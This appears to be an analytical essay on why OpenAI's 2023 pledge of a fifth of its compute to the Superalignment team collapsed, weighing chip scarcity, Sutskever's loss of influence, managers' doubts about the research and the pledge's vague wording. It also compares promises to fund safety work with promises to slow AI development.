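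OpenAI's supply of chips was also growing. If its stock grew steadily between Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, it had the equivalent of roughly 170,000 H100 chips when it closed the team in May 2024. An allocation fixed at 20,000 chips would have fallen from a fifth of the stock to about 12%, so it should have become easier to provide. Yet five of Kahn's sources said that getting compute became harder over those months. A shortage can explain this only if demand grew faster than supply. That may well have happened, but nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to check.

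Customer demand would have caused a compute shortage even if OpenAI had had no competitors. Rivals made it more expensive to keep customers waiting, since some could leave for Google. It isn't clear how much of the pressure on the Superalignment team came from rival labs and how much from ChatGPT's popularity.

### Sutskever's lost standing

The five sources who said the trouble was worst after the board crisis didn't describe it as revenge. A team can lose budget arguments because its senior advocate has left, without anyone wishing it harm.

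Revenge is another possible explanation. Murati, who helped decide on the team's requests according to Kahn's sources, was interim chief executive for the first two days of the crisis. She used the time to push for the return of Altman and Brockman, according to *Wild Times at OpenAI, Do Generative AI and Politics Mix?*. So after November, at least one of the people judging the team's requests had worked to reverse a dismissal that Sutskever, the team's leader, had voted for. But Sutskever soon changed sides, and OpenAI published the team's main paper only a month later. Most of the work for that paper was presumably finished before the crisis, so it doesn't show how the team was faring by then, but managers who wanted to punish the team might not have wanted to publicise its research.

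Sutskever testified at the Musk trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). He had therefore lost confidence in Altman about eight months before OpenAI made the pledge. The company still promised his project a fifth of its compute, despite bad relations between the two men, at least on Sutskever's side. If politics caused the pledge's collapse, it was probably because Sutskever had lost openly and was no longer there to argue.

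The quarrel was also partly commercial. Fortune (2023) reported the day after the dismissal that the two men had disagreed about how quickly to turn generative AI into products and how to limit the harm to the public. The executive who wanted to move more slowly lost, and his side's research then got less compute. This was company politics, but commercial pressure helped to cause it.

One of Kahn's sources said the shortage was there from the beginning. If that is right, Sutskever failed to get the team its chips even while he was chief scientist and sat on the board, and his later loss of influence can explain only why the shortage got worse.

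Sutskever hasn't publicly blamed compute for his departure. In an October 2025 deposition quoted by Calcalist, he said he "had a big new vision" that seemed to suit a new company better. He had been away from the team for months when he resigned, so his reasons for leaving are weak evidence about its compute budget.

OpenAI later closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, which suggests that its treatment of safety teams didn't depend only on one feud. Murati had announced her departure on 25 September 2024, according to Platformer, before either team closed. However, neither team needed many GPUs.

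### Doubts about the research

Managers may have thought the GPUs were better used on other projects. A manager could have taken superintelligence seriously and still doubted that superalignment research could make good use of a fifth of the company's GPUs in 2023.

Leike had given some grounds for doubting the project. He told Wiblin that he didn't think anything the field had so far was "really ready to just be run at scale". When Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the project's chance of success at 15%, Leike pointed out that the market was about succeeding within four years. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually work at 85%. Someone whose estimate was closer to the market's would have needed a lot of persuading to give the project thousands of GPUs.

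If doubts of this kind decided the outcome, we would expect McGrew to have given the team reasons specific to each project, and stronger proposals to have been approved. Kahn reports neither. He does report that the team's more ambitious ideas suffered. Sceptical managers would have rejected those first, but a chip shortage would have had the same effect, because ambitious ideas need the most chips.

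Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike is the best evidence for this explanation. They wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". This would be an odd objection to the Superalignment team, whose own work was largely experimental. But the team experimented on existing models to learn about much smarter ones, whereas Altman and Brockman wanted to learn about the models OpenAI was going to release.

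Their preference can't be separated cleanly from commercial interest. Leike told Filan that the commercial success of reinforcement learning from human feedback had made labs more eager to invest in such research. The scarcer chips are, the more promising a project without an obvious use in products has to be to get them.

### What OpenAI wrote and what it meant

The pledge gave no clear way to calculate the 20%, which made it easy to refuse the team compute but doesn't explain why anyone wanted to. A manager who wanted to help could have interpreted the same vague wording generously.

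OpenAI credits the announcement only to Leike and Sutskever, who had more to lose from loose wording than anyone else at the company, so the vagueness probably wasn't a deliberate loophole. Other executives may have edited the text, but Leike had his own reasons to leave it open, since he didn't know how much compute the work would need or which teams would use it. He and Sutskever probably didn't expect to have to enforce the promise against their own colleagues.

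OpenAI says outsiders misunderstood the pledge. But if its leaders meant the promise to be company-wide from the start, they should have been able to tell the team how the 20% worked. One source says they never did. OpenAI also has not pointed to other teams that used the compute or to chips set aside for later.

A harsher explanation is that the company never intended to provide the compute and wanted only the recruits and the good press. Kahn wrote that his sources' accounts "call into question how serious OpenAI ever was" about the pledge. Leike had told Wiblin that "nobody forced them to" make it, and offered this as evidence of sincerity. It is weak evidence, since a company can also volunteer a promise because it expects to benefit.

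Still, Leike and Sutskever almost certainly meant what they wrote. Sutskever made the problem his main research focus, and the whole plan depended on having the chips. But the two of them didn't decide how OpenAI divided its compute. Nobody has said publicly who approved the 20%, or whether McGrew and Murati had agreed to provide it. The managers in charge of the budget may never have planned for the pledge.

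### How the causes fit together

These explanations work better together than alone. Compute was scarce, so keeping the promise meant giving up other work, and company politics determined which team went short. The vague wording then let managers deny the Superalignment team compute without admitting that they were breaking a commitment.

In one likely sequence, the team started with a small budget in the summer of 2023. It was new, few of its methods were ready for large experiments, and no document specified how many GPU hours it was owed, so it could have fallen short of 20% without anybody deciding to break the pledge. In November, demand for ChatGPT exceeded OpenAI's capacity, and within two weeks of the developer conference Sutskever was no longer on the team. By early 2024 its researchers probably had more experiments they wanted to run, but nobody powerful was left to argue that they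 should get the compute.

If chips had been plentiful, losing Sutskever would have mattered much less, because the company could have granted the team's requests while giving up little. If Sutskever had kept his position, the team would probably still have been short of compute, but it might have won some of the arguments. If the pledge had set a fixed number of GPU hours for each quarter, managers could still have refused, but they would have known that the team could prove a breach.

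The compute shortage is the best documented of the five causes, but its link to particular refusals is inferred. The account of Sutskever's lost influence comes from several people who knew the team's work, but they were naturally sympathetic to the team, and one of them disagreed about the timing. Doubts about the research probably played some part, given what Altman and Brockman wrote. There is little evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive anyone in July 2023.

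Four sets of records would do a lot to settle the question:

- **The team's requests for extra compute, with dates and outcomes.** If most requests were already failing in August 2023, Sutskever's fall wasn't the main cause. If the refusals bunched around September, November and May, product launches probably were.
- **Other teams' requests.** If capability researchers heard "no" just as often, the shortage explains most of what happened. The most useful comparison would be with a capability team whose work was also years away from a product. If that team kept its chips, a general impatience with long-range research can't be the reason.
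- **GPU time for superintelligence alignment outside the team.** A large amount before May 2024 would support OpenAI's version. A jump afterwards would suggest that the leadership objected to the team and not to the research.
- **The internal decision to make the pledge.** A schedule from mid-2023, or a list of the executives who agreed to it, would show whether anyone had planned to deliver the compute.

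OpenAI could release approval rates for the first two without revealing how many chips it had.

### A promise to spend, not to slow down

Even a complete explanation of why the pledge collapsed would apply to only one kind of promise. The pledge required OpenAI to set aside a share of its chips for safety research but left it free to train and release models as fast as it could. Shapira objected to this in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, published the month the pledge was announced.

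A lab that sets aside 20,000 chips gives up a fixed amount, which it will miss less as it buys more. A lab that slows down falls further behind for as long as its rivals keep going. If only the size of the sacrifice mattered, a company that fails to keep a promise to set aside chips should be even less likely to keep a promise to slow down. But OpenAI did stop some of its most important work for weeks in 2026, so the failure of its compute pledge is weak evidence about promises to stop in an emergency. It is more relevant to promises to go slowly for years without an emergency.

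The team also had the unusual goal of automating its own field. Leike acknowledged to Filan that a model able to take over much of alignment research could probably do capability research too, for instance by running experiments on how to train models with less compute. He argued that alignment would still gain more because it was the smaller field, so the same help would make a bigger difference. But the overlap made part of the plan useful to the rest of OpenAI. The company has since made an automated researcher, the part of the plan with the clearest commercial value, one of its top priorities.

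If a lab promised to fund slow research by people, such as fifty theorists for ten years, the results might never help it build a better model, and managers would have fewer selfish reasons to keep the promise. In this respect the Superalignment team had an advantage over more traditional safety research.

The team was worse off in another respect, because it needed chips, the resource that everyone else at OpenAI wanted most. Theorists need offices and salaries but few GPUs. Running the pledged chips for 2024 would have cost roughly $340 million, enough to pay for 340 researchers, more than thirteen times the size of the team, at an assumed $1 million a year each. In 2023, OpenAI could raise money from investors far more easily than it could get chips at short notice, so a promise of salaries might have survived the same ten months.

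Leike told Filan there was room for much more theoretical work than people were doing. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, went further in a June 2026 interview that Reed summarises. Irving thinks the labs' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. He wants companies to slow down now while researchers pursue a much broader range of theoretical and experimental work. If Irving is right, OpenAI could have delivered all the compute it promised and still lacked an alignment method that anyone had good reason to trust.

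Some of the team's troubles would affect human-led research just as much. A lab can leave posts unfilled, or move safety staff onto a product launch, supposedly for one quarter, as easily as it can refuse a request for GPUs. Theorists who relied on one senior person for protection would also be at risk if that person lost a boardroom fight. If the lab promised them a budget without specifying an amount, they would find it as hard as the Superalignment team did to prove that they were getting too little.

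A pledge to fund a set number of researchers would leave less room for one excuse. OpenAI could always say that most of the 20% of compute it had pledged was still to come, but researchers can start work as soon as a lab hires them. If a lab promised to fund fifty researchers and had hired five after a year, it couldn't plausibly claim that it was waiting because the other forty-five would be more useful later.
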